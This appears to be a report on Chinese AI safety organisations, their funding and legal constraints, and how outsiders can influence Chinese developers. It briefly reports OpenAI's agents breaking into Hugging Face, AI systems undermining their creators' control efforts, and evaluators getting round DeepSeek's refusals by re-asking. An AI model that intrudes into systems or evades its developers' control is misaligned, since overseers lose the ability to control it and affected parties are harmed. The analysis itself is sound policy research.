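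Some of the people behind CnAISDA are worried about catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, told the 2024 World AI Conference that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, who heads I-AIIG and advises the State Council, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, publicly presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said it had government support.

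A document from the launch also called for scientific agreement on red lines and early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Its other requests included action against disinformation and help for developing countries. The name is also a compromise, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

CnAISDA falls further short on the second criterion. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. For comparison, they reported that Britain's institute had a budget of £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. They concluded that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions, and saw few signs that it would test models itself.

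Its known activities since then mostly fit that description. It issued a revised set of safety commitments in July 2025. A year later it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai about frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy among the co-hosts, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The agenda covered evaluation, standards and cooperation. Member institutions can organise events like this with their existing staff.

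CnAISDA, a network without staff, is the other hard case. If it closed, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab would still test models, and Tsinghua would still publish research. But foreign institutes would lose an obvious Chinese body to contact, and it isn't otherwise clear whom they should call. CnAISDA is therefore useful for diplomacy, but counting it as an additional safety organisation would mean counting its members' work twice.

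The same standard would exclude some foreign institutes. Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing bodies, so CnAISDA's structure isn't a sign that China is unusually insincere. But if preventing catastrophe isn't the main purpose of any member, putting the members in a network doesn't create an organisation with that purpose.

### The centres at Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab

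Tsinghua's AI safety hub opened in July 2026, so it has only a short track record. A university can open a hub by hiring 20 researchers or by giving existing professors a shared name and a website. To meet the second criterion, the hub would need its own staff positions and a budget that lasts beyond a single grant. It can't meet the fourth, because Tsinghua is a state university and its president, like most Chinese university presidents, is a Party official.

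It is also easy to confuse with another new hub on the same campus. In April 2026, Tsinghua and the United Nations University launched a hub for ethical and responsible AI development, which I-AIIG hosts. I-AIIG's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026) gives its aim as connecting research, policy and practice on global challenges. The hub's programme covers the benefits and ethics of AI broadly, so it would be a mistake to count the hub as a centre for long-term safety.

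Shanghai AI Lab's safety centre has a stronger record than either hub because of its model tests and its risk framework. If it were a separate organisation, it would probably meet the first two criteria easily.

But it is part of a state-backed lab that builds its own models. Elmgren and Guest wrote in 2024 that the lab's main aims were to support Chinese industry and achieve technical breakthroughs, and that safety wasn't its stated focus. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, cares about severe risks, so the safety researchers are probably well protected for now, but a later director could decide to use the lab's computing power for something else.

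The lab's governance researchers also helped launch a separate Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory in July 2024. They worked with a local centre that tests and certifies information security, with support from two city departments. The new laboratory aims to research standards, build technical tools for governance, promote cooperation and serve the AI industry. These aims don't make preventing catastrophe its main purpose.

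### Relaxing the criteria

The number of Chinese organisations depends much more on independence than on any other criterion:

| Standard | Organisations that meet it |
|---|---|
| All four criteria | Concordia AI, if no developer or state body provides most of its money |
| Without independence | Concordia AI and, if a department counts, Shanghai AI Lab's safety centre |
| Without independence, and with a mixed purpose allowed | Also Beijing-AISI |
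| Without independence or own staff, and with a mixed purpose allowed | Also CnAISDA |

Tsinghua's hub could join the second row once its purpose and staffing are clearer.

Dropping the staff requirement alone changes nothing, because CnAISDA still isn't independent. Dropping the main-purpose requirement alone adds commercial testers such as RealAI and independent think tanks such as the Intellisia Institute, which studies international relations. China therefore has organisations outside the state that work on AI in some way, but very few of them focus on catastrophe. Dropping the location requirement adds foreign groups that study China, but the question is about Chinese organisations.

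Which standard to use depends on the purpose. A foreign safety institute seeking a partner for joint tests doesn't need that partner to be independent, since state-backed bodies have the staff, computers and contacts. A funder who wants an organisation that can criticise both companies and officials does need independence, and would find at most one candidate, Concordia AI. If Concordia AI closed, or turned out to depend on a developer's money, it would again be true that China has no independent organisation devoted to long-term AI safety.

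It is safer to say only that there is no public sign of an independent Chinese organisation that mainly does technical research on how to control future AI systems. The small group that Lao Mein described in 2023 came close, but it relied on its founder's savings, which are a poor basis for research that may take decades.

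## Why are independent long-term safety organisations scarce in China?

The best-supported reasons are legal and financial. Chinese donors rarely pay for unconventional causes, and foreign donors have to work through a system that the public security authorities oversee. Careers, the role of the state and experts' beliefs about advanced AI probably matter too, but much of the evidence for these comes from a few conversations and observers' guesses.

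### Missing organisations and missing work

China has at most one independent organisation devoted to long-term safety, Concordia AI, yet Chinese research on frontier risk has grown several times over since 2023. This is much closer to what we would expect if Chinese experts care about catastrophe but can't easily found or fund a group of their own, and so do the research at a university, a state lab or a company. If they didn't care, there would be few papers as well as few organisations.

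Some common explanations are really about a different shortage, the thin safety testing at many companies. The table separates the two.

| Explanation | What it would explain | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Law on charities and foreign money | Missing organisations | The rules are documented, but their effect on AI safety groups is an inference |
| Few private donors | Missing organisations | Documented for Chinese giving in general, unmeasured for AI safety |
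| Careers | Mostly missing organisations | Anecdotes that fit where researchers work |
| Safety standards are the state's job | Both | The state's role is documented, but companies' deference is largely a guess |
| Beliefs about advanced AI | Mostly missing work | Documented for some experts, with evidence on the other side |
| Political caution | Missing advocacy more than missing research | One professor's remark and observers' reports |
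| Leaving new dangers to the leaders | Missing work at companies | Conjecture |

### Registering a charity and taking foreign money

China's charities grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, amid corruption scandals, inconsistent regulation and official worries about grassroots groups. The 2016 Charity Law set clearer rules on legal status, tax incentives and fundraising. In return, charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, according to ChinaTalk's October 2026 article *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Under Article 4 of the law, as ChinaTalk quotes it, charity work takes place "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China".

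The government wanted private money for schools, health care and poverty relief, but it didn't want charities to become an independent source of political organisation. Nathan Labenz came to a similar view during his July 2026 trip. He reported on The Cognitive Revolution that people can set up non-profits in China, but the approval process is restrictive and most approved groups provide services for an obvious social problem. Teaching students about AI risk might count as such a service, but campaigning for a ministry to slow down AI development almost certainly wouldn't.

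The second statute is the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, which may be more important for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk. It requires a foreign non-profit to either register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. Suppose an American foundation wants to pay three researchers in Beijing to study how people could control future AI systems. It can't just send them a grant, and the obvious partner is a university. The researchers might well get their money, but they would probably end up as university staff instead of founding an organisation.

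Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad, but in the years after the Overseas NGO Law they shifted to getting 80% to 90% from within China. This is strong evidence that the law changed who pays for Chinese non-profits. It is weaker evidence that the law affected AI safety groups, because hardly any existed in China before it, so there was little foreign funding to lose.

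Neither law singles out AI, and there is no well-known case of officials refusing to register an AI safety group. Concordia AI has survived under these rules, and in spring 2026 it said it would welcome seven new team members over the coming months, in research, events, safety testing and other work. Founders can also register a company instead of a charity, but they then have to find customers or investors. That is easier for a firm that helps developers pass the filing than for one that studies systems nobody has built yet.

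Foreign funding can also be hard to get. According to Lao Mein's *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, the founder of China's only technical alignment group was paying for it himself in 2023 and couldn't navigate Western non-profit funding. Lao Mein didn't blame Chinese law for this. He also wondered why Chinese effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) weren't funding the founder, and guessed that each side assumed the other would already have got in touch if money was needed.

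### Who would pay?

The Western AI safety field grew through donations from a few rich people. Labenz says that someone with an unpopular idea about AI only had to convince one wealthy patron, and that essentially the whole American AI safety community exists because of this. A ChinaTalk article estimates that Western donors now give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety.

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. This gap can't explain why China has so little money for AI safety. ChinaTalk's estimate of Western AI safety funding equals 0.04% to 0.11% of American giving. The same share of Chinese donations would be roughly $9 million to $23 million a year, which could pay for several small research groups, though not for a field as large as the American one.

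The causes Chinese donors choose therefore seem to matter more than how much they give. In 2023, 37% of the money went to health, a quarter to education and about a tenth to scientific research. Seven in ten of the biggest philanthropists gave to education. The government already recognises these causes as useful, so donors who support them take little political risk. AI safety could count as scientific research, so the law doesn't obviously prevent donors from funding it. It may lack their support simply because no rich Chinese donor has taken an interest.

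Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, worth $2.2 trillion between them. According to ChinaTalk, one or two could finance a sizeable AI safety field. Scandals, notably the Guo Meimei affair of 2011, have damaged public trust in Chinese charities, but distrust among small donors wouldn't stop a billionaire from funding ten researchers.

Where the money comes from also makes independence harder. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese giving in 2023 and individuals 22%. In America, individuals supplied 67%, foundations 19% and companies 7%. The Chinese companies with the most reason to fund AI safety are the ones that build AI. A group that relied on their donations might do excellent research, but it would fail the independence test in the previous section.

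ChinaTalk says independent Chinese AI safety "has basically no money". Nobody has published a total, so this is an informed judgement. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reasonably notes that national donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers. Concordia AI's income alone could change that judgement.

The funding gap will probably widen. ChinaTalk predicts that Western giving to AI safety will pass $1 billion by next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make some of their staff and investors much richer. It doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale foreign funding of Chinese organisations, even if officials fully accepted the case for dealing with AI risk.

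Without donors, safety work has to attract customers or state support. ChinaTalk noted in March 2026 that philanthropy pays for much of the deeper safety work in the West, so that work doesn't have to be profitable. Chinese demand comes mainly from companies that need to satisfy the regulator, so there are buyers for tests that help a chatbot through the filing but none for research on whether future systems would resist shutdown.

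### Why the researchers are at universities

Chinese graduates who worry about AI risk have few ways to work on it. ChinaTalk's author, who used to live in Beijing, met many talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full time. But people still expected them to get a "real" job eventually. Apart from poorly funded doctorates and a handful of posts, there was no established path into the field, so AI safety was "more of a hobby".

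A university post comes with a salary, students and a title that parents and officials understand, and the university is already registered. Labenz thinks Chinese academia took up AI safety faster than American academia did, though he can't fully explain why. He also noticed that this affects who does the work, since most of the safety researchers he met had risen step by step through doctorates and junior posts and resembled American professors much more than the eccentrics who started the field in America.

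State bodies offer another career path, but few positions. ChinaTalk notes that TC260's AI safety working group, which it considers arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China, has only a few. ChinaTalk also expects a field organised around the state to be more hierarchical, with more emphasis on credentials. A 23-year-old with an unusual idea can pursue it for years at a small American non-profit, but in China she would more likely need a doctorate first, and then a supervisor or an official who liked the idea.

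The most vivid but least reliable account of pay and prestige is Lao Mein's May 2023 post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*. Lao Mein guessed that only 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them supposedly expatriates and effective altruists. Colleagues he talked to about AI risk usually found it interesting and said they would consider switching if a company working on it paid a lot, but then they went back to their tasks. He concluded that the way to make the field prestigious was to overpay researchers and have them tell their friends.

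Lao Mein guessed that the best machine learning graduates started on more than $100,000 a year, star researchers earned perhaps a few million, and competent graduates earned about $30,000. If the last figure was roughly right, a donor could have hired ten capable people for about $300,000 a year. Many Western donors could easily have afforded that, which suggests that high salaries weren't the main obstacle in 2023, though pay has probably risen since.

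Lao Mein also claimed that Chinese people distrust altruism and penalise weird ideas more harshly than Americans do, but offered only personal impressions as evidence. Several readers objected, including one who knew many young Chinese people trying to do good. The narrower claim that effective altruism's recruitment style puts people off is more believable. Some groups wanted to hire only people who would promise never to work on making AI more capable, and Lao Mein wrote that Chinese researchers found such tests repugnant. An engineer with one obvious source of well-paid work would give up a lot of income by making that promise.

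Better careers are now appearing, but inside companies. In October 2026, ByteDance's model unit, Seed, reportedly formed an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its best models. The new team's work is much closer to frontier risk than that of ByteDance's data and safety department, and its ten posts would equal Lao Mein's low estimate for the whole country three years earlier.

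ByteDance's hiring supports the idea that Chinese researchers will do safety work if the pay is adequate. It may also make hiring harder for independent groups, which can't match a large company's salaries or computing power. China could end up with many more safety researchers and still have only one independent organisation.

### Is safety the state's job?

ChinaTalk observed in March 2026 that people in China assume the state is responsible for both AI safety and the direction of the market. If most people think this way, a private group that tries to test models or write standards will look unnecessary to donors and presumptuous to officials. Developers may also see no reason to publish their own limits, which is one possible reason Chinese companies never published safety frameworks they had promised.

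The CAC decides which chatbots can launch, TC260 writes the standards and CAICT runs tests. The state's role is easier to document than what the companies are thinking. Labenz heard how closely companies work with the regulator, but he calls his explanation of why they don't publish frameworks a guess. He thinks companies expect the government's standards to get stricter and are prepared to meet them.

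Even Chinese experts who fear that AI could be catastrophic tend to look to the state for a solution, while an American with the same fear might start a campaign group or a research institute. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in late 2025 that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. According to AI Safety in China, he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers hadn't agreed on whether the country needed a general AI law at all.

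State responsibility for AI safety is compatible with independent groups. Britain has a government AI safety institute and many independent organisations, and CAICT chose to work with Concordia AI. Outsiders can also do work that state bodies can't. When a ChinaTalk writer became interested in AI safety in 2019, many ideas that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction and had no chance politically. Researchers could pursue them anyway because they didn't need official approval. A government is likely to fund such ideas only after they become respectable, so leaving safety to the state may do the most harm to Chinese research that has no obvious use yet.

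Safety also competes with other aims inside state institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models such as Emu3.5, and Shanghai AI Lab makes the InternLM family. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database, so it does a lot of safety research despite its mixed mission.

### What Chinese experts expect from AI

Chinese policy emphasises using AI more than building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Singer and colleagues found that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and encouraged its spread across the economy. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, discussed the same pragmatic outlook in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* in October 2025. In September 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful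 but governable. People who see AI mainly as a tool for factories and hospitals will worry more about it malfunctioning than about losing control of a superintelligence.

In its November 2025 safety report, the state think tank CAICT gave loss of control of AGI medium-to-low priority, even though it considered the risk extremely severe. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and it judged loss of control unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It gave high priority to severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems, and medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which were less severe but likely. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

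The ranking therefore depends heavily on an estimate of likelihood, which can change. CAICT published the ranking eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident didn't involve AGI, but it made it harder to treat every form of lost control as a distant problem. CAICT had already begun to focus more on these risks in February 2026, when it added loss of control and deception to its safety benchmark.

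Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, said in a December 2025 lecture that AGI would take 15 to 20 years, which would put its arrival between about 2040 and 2045. He described AGI as truly autonomous and highly adaptive, and said it would require breakthroughs in "physical intelligence" and in "biological intelligence", which includes brain-computer interfaces. A model that automated most office work, or most AI research, might not meet that definition.

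Zhang is not complacent about AI risks either. In the same lecture he said that the threat of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium, and warned that deception was becoming more prominent in models and that agents would create unpredictable chains of failures. In early 2026, the two most active groups of scholars drafting model AI laws both published proposals for dealing with extreme risks from advanced AI, including loss of control.

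These views might help explain why officials and companies haven't put more into long-term safety. They don't explain the scarcity of independent organisations very well, because such groups don't need most experts to agree with them. The American groups needed only a few convinced people and a patron to start when the field was extremely fringe, and China now has plenty of researchers who publish on these risks. A long timeline might even be a reason to found an independent organisation, since companies are unlikely to pay for research that may not matter for 15 years.

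### Is the topic politically unwelcome?

Labenz asked a Chinese professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether he and his colleagues read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about the race to superintelligence. He said they didn't really, because it was "too political". Its treatment of US-China rivalry could scare people off. He was also surprised to hear that Americans compare estimates of the probability of doom over lunch.

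This remark suggests that Chinese researchers avoid particular ways of talking about catastrophic risk. A story in which the Chinese government wins or loses a race for superintelligence is a comment on national strategy, whereas a paper on whether agents resist shutdown is a technical contribution. But this is one anonymous remark, and it doesn't show that the professor felt unable to study catastrophic risk, since he had published on AI safety for years.

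Suspicion of foreign motives makes this worse. Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western operation to slow the country down, though he met nobody who said they believed it. After the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that China suspects American safety rhetoric is meant to "lock it in second place". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for the leading labs to slow development, the state newspaper China Daily described this as a "self-serving bid for profit".

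American policy gives some grounds for this suspicion. The two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly partly because the two sides expected to discuss different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder how warnings about AI fit with restrictions on China's access to chips.

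President Xi Jinping's speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is the best evidence on whether the topic itself is unwelcome. He had never attended the conference before. He said, in Matt Sheehan's translation, that the faster AI advances, "the more rapidly safeguards against loss of control must improve". He also discussed how people should live alongside machines that think, and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Xi has discussed loss of control of technology at a Politburo study session as well.

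After the president's speech, it is hard to argue that loss of control is a forbidden subject, and a professor applying for a grant to study it can now quote him. The speech was also a change for the top leadership. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, experts had written about threats to human survival, but the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

Labenz thinks Xi meant more than social control, though a sceptic could reply that he only wants to stop AI from weakening the Party. Chinese officials do worry about political stability, and Chen Yixin put it first in his list of AI risks. But Xi also asked how humans should coexist with thinking machines, and a leader who cared only about what chatbots say wouldn't need to ask that.

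The speech is much less encouraging for independent organisations. Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response are jobs for the government, and Xi's support for those systems doesn't give a private group permission to criticise them. Concordia AI shows, however, that some criticism of companies is possible. It publishes its tests of Chinese models on the open internet in both Chinese and English, and Labenz saw no sign that this had caused it trouble.

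Calls for China to slow down are more likely to cross the limit. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Some Western safety groups exist largely to argue that frontier progress is the problem, wherever it happens. A Chinese group that said so would contradict national policy, and Labenz found no appetite for political activism of any kind. Political caution therefore explains the absence of Chinese campaigners for a pause much better than it explains the absence of independent research labs.

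### Leaving new dangers to the leaders

Labenz's last explanation is that Chinese companies, particularly start-ups trying to catch up with America, may think that releasing a model adds little danger if OpenAI and Anthropic have offered similar ones for a year without disaster. He compares this with Meta's attitude when it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and thinks events so far have supported Meta's view. He admits that the parallel is a plausible story and not something Chinese companies told him.

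His impression was that large technology companies such as Alibaba, Ant and Tencent were more inclined to work on safety than the start-ups. Senior leaders at one of them insisted that they cared about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Large companies may be more inclined to do this work because they have more to lose, more money to spend or a closer relationship with the government. But the difference fits the explanation only loosely, since the large Chinese companies are also following the American leaders.

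Even if this explanation is right, it only accounts for missing tests. A developer a year behind the frontier might save money by relying on others' experience, but that gives researchers no reason not to found an institute. Labs in other countries can also find out whether a level of ability is dangerous before that developer reaches it, but long-term safety is largely about levels that nobody has reached.

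The argument gets weaker as the gap closes. In July 2026 Labenz put the gap at around nine months, and said that Chinese agents had just begun to work as well as Anthropic's had in late 2025. The same month, ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian security think tank, cited estimates that a Chinese lab could be as little as four months from a model like Anthropic's Mythos. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that Chinese models would soon have comparable capabilities and risks.

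Mythos also undermines the argument because Anthropic considered it too powerful to release to the general public, so a follower couldn't point to a year of harmless public use. If a Chinese lab published the weights of a similar model, it would be running the first public test. The American models' safeguards wouldn't come with the Chinese weights, and the Chinese model's own safeguards may be easy to bypass. ASPI reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had got round DeepSeek's refusals on cybersecurity by asking again.

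## How can outside researchers encourage safety practice inside Chinese companies?

Outside researchers have the best record when they publish something Chinese engineers can copy, such as a test or a written procedure. Work on Chinese standards may eventually matter more, because companies have to follow the standards, but it is hard to show that outsiders have changed one. There are plausible arguments for the other routes, such as public ratings, scientists' dialogues and safety jobs at Chinese developers, but little evidence that they work.

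"Outside" here means outside the companies. That includes a professor at Fudan University as well as a researcher in London, though the professor can reach people whom the London researcher can't. The table ranks the routes by the strength of the public evidence that they have changed what a company does.

| Route | Best evidence | Strength | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing tests and frameworks | DeepSeek ran public safety benchmarks on R1, and Z.ai staff co-wrote a risk framework | Moderate | Anyone |
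| Standards work through the AIIA and TC260 | 17 companies signed a pledge that resembles the Seoul text | Strong that standards change companies, weak that outsiders change standards | Mostly people at Chinese institutions |
| Customers, investors and foreign law | ByteDance promised better safeguards after complaints from American film studios | Weak, and about copyright | Large customers, rights holders, regulators |
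| Public ratings | Z.ai answered a survey | Weak | Organisations with testers and a reputation |
| Scientists' dialogues | Two company leaders backed red lines that their companies didn't adopt | Weak for companies | Senior scientists |
| A job at a developer | No public case | Weak | Mostly Chinese-speaking engineers and lawyers |
| Joint research with universities | No public case | Weak | Academics |
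| Translation | No public case | Very weak | Bilingual people |

This ranking is a little unfair to routes that work in private. For example, if a safety researcher at Moonshot talked her manager into delaying a model, nobody outside the company would hear of it.

### How the safety framework travelled to China

The history of published safety frameworks shows how far a foreign idea can spread. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The idea was easy to copy. A company names the dangerous abilities a model could have, tests for them, and decides in advance what to do if a model has them.

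Chinese institutions quickly took up the idea of safety frameworks. CAICT and Concordia AI were looking for Chinese equivalents by March 2024, two months before Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish one. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a complete framework.

Within two years, a state-backed Chinese lab had adopted the practice much as Western companies had designed it. But the Chinese companies had not. The three that had signed in Seoul missed their deadline, and the lab could not require any developer to use its framework.

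The most likely reason is that the burden falls on different people at each step. A researcher who writes a framework gets a publication, and a state lab gains standing abroad, but a company that adopts the framework may have to hold back a model while its rivals release theirs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the history of CnAISDA. Worries about frontier risk began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and became more respectable after prominent Chinese figures joined the Bletchley Park summit and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Ideas about safety can therefore spread between rival political systems without a treaty. But as of June 2025 this had not led to substantive domestic policy, least of all to rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

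Outside researchers came closest to influencing safety practice inside a Chinese company in November 2026, when three people from Z.ai co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. Outsiders could probably do more good by helping Z.ai apply the framework to a named model and publish the result than by writing another one.

### Publishing tests and procedures

Testing a model takes a company much less work if someone else has already written the questions, grading code and instructions. DeepSeek evaluated R1 on six public safety benchmarks, and Shanghai AI Lab ran part of its testing on free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. These are the clearest cases of Chinese organisations using outsiders' safety work, though either might have done as much testing with its own tools.

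Companies also choose which parts of outside research to copy. DeepSeek ran public hacking benchmarks on V4.1-Flash and treated the high scores as an achievement. Researchers who publish a test of a dangerous ability should therefore also propose how developers should respond to the results. For example, they could propose a score above which the developer gives software defenders a month with the model before releasing the weights. It would also help Chinese developers if the test had Chinese instructions and ran on modest hardware. Since many of them publish weights, it would help to include an attempt to train away the model's refusals.

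Outside researchers can publish safety tests and procedures without a visa, a Chinese partner or a company's permission. The main drawback is that a developer can train a model to do well on a published test of dangerous abilities. Cybersecurity firms handle a similar problem by publishing general practices and sharing operational details only within trusted groups. Similarly, it's fairly safe to publish a procedure for assessing risks, reporting incidents or deciding who can approve a release, but working exploits and detailed biology questions need more care.

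### Standards

Outsiders can reach many companies at once by getting a test into a standard. If Singer is right that the Seoul text inspired the AIIA pledge, the pledge is the best sign that foreign ideas can enter the system. The AIIA's earlier recommendations on algorithms also contributed to binding rules.

Timing seems to matter a great deal. The main security standard for generative AI had already lost its passage on frontier risks when the draft was published, so anyone who waited for the draft before asking for those risks to be covered was probably too late. The people with real influence are the members of the working group and those they ask for advice.

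Public argument may do little to encourage safety practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense debate among academics and commentators that seems to have limited influence on policy, while the CAC keeps its influence through TC260's technical documents. A Chinese professor with a well-tested method for measuring self-replication might therefore have more effect by taking it to TC260 than by writing a newspaper article. Concordia AI thinks the next thing to watch is whether TC260's AI safety working group issues an updated plan for safety standards.

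Foreigners mostly have to work through Chinese colleagues. Employees of Chinese developers have better access, and 80,000 Hours suggests that policy staff at these companies could work on standards and best practice through the AIIA. The work is slow, and people who do it may also have to help write rules on political content.

### Foreign customers, investors and law

The best-documented case of foreign pressure on a Chinese AI product concerns copyright. ByteDance released the video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and within days users were making fake film scenes with famous actors. Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US* reports that the company replied that it was taking steps to strengthen its safeguards. This was only a promise, but ByteDance made it quickly, and the company had a large business abroad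 and opponents who could sue.

This kind of pressure is harder to apply over catastrophic risk, because no company has the direct stake that a film studio has in its films. Customers can apply it by asking for test results before signing a contract. Z.ai offers its models through American cloud services, including Amazon's, and a cloud provider could require a safety evaluation before it hosts a model. *Red Lines* similarly recommends that the US Commerce Department set security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Customers who download the weights have much less influence, since they may never deal with the developer.

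Commercial demand seems to affect how companies think about safety. ByteDance's model unit, Seed, set up its Alignment and Preparedness team partly because its staff believe safety will decide whether companies can use models on a large scale, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. But customers who want reliable agents won't necessarily pay to test whether the same models could help someone make a pathogen.

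Investors have little influence over DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control when the company raised 50 billion yuan in 2026, and the Chinese government was among the investors, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent are easier to influence because they are publicly listed, which 80,000 Hours thinks puts them under more pressure to show social responsibility.

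The EU's AI Act is the most relevant foreign law. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties.

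Some Chinese models probably pass that threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold. The Act is hard to enforce against a company that only posts weights online, because it may have no staff or bank account in Europe, whereas a company that sells a paid service there has revenue to lose. The European Commission could fine such developers only from August 2026, so there has been little time for a test case. There is no public sign yet that the Act has changed how a Chinese developer tests its models.

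### Public ratings

A safety rating is supposed to influence a company by embarrassing it or by informing customers who consult the rating. The only visible effect of the Future of Life Institute's index in China is that Z.ai answered the institute's questions. Z.ai's grade still fell between the last two editions.

DeepSeek's record is discouraging. Its documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, didn't mention any safety tests, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said it would be "extremely irresponsible" if the company had skipped them. Despite this criticism from an American newsletter, the report on V4.1-Flash, nine months after V3.2, had no safety section either.

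Outside ratings may have encouraged Z.ai's staged release and Moonshot's limits on hacking, but the timing doesn't show that they did. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered both measures within three months of reporting a sharp rise in its risk scores. But in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and President Xi had spoken about loss of control, and Chinese models were becoming much better at hacking. Any of these could have led the companies to act even without the ratings. A statement from Moonshot about why it acted would be stronger evidence than the order of events.

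Good ratings are expensive because raters have to keep testing new models. Independent bodies that test American and Chinese models in the same way are probably best placed to produce them, since a Chinese company can easily dismiss a rating from the US government as an act of rivalry. According to *Red Lines*, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months late.

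### Scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023 to agree on short public statements about severe risks. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Z.ai's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research backed five red lines. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, participants agreed that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", in a statement quoted by 80,000 Hours.

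Chinese scientists can cite the warnings from these meetings at home, where the signatures of Chinese colleagues make them harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda. The evidence that the meetings influence companies is weak, since the AIIA pledge includes none of the five red lines.

Dialogues may have a larger effect on government. Singer and colleagues thought a speech by Xi suggested that the experts behind CnAISDA, several of whom regularly attend such meetings, might be influencing the leadership. If so, dialogues could reach companies indirectly, through officials or people who write standards. For example, Zhou Bowen, who runs TC260's working group on AI safety, spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026. A conversation with him could have more effect than a joint statement with 30 signatures.

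Few people can use this route, because the organisers invite senior scientists and former officials. A junior researcher can still draft background papers or suggest technical questions for the next meeting.

### Taking a job at a Chinese developer

Someone inside a company can see models before release and talk to the people who decide when to launch them. 80,000 Hours recommends jobs in technical research, on subjects such as alignment, robustness or interpretability, and in policy, including designing internal rules and advising officials. For technical research, it names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu, SenseTime, Z.ai and the testing firm RealAI. For policy, it mentions the research institutes at Tencent and Alibaba, and compliance posts such as DeepSeek's "AGI Legal Counsel". At a company with no such team, a person could start in government relations,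 strategy or the chief executive's office.

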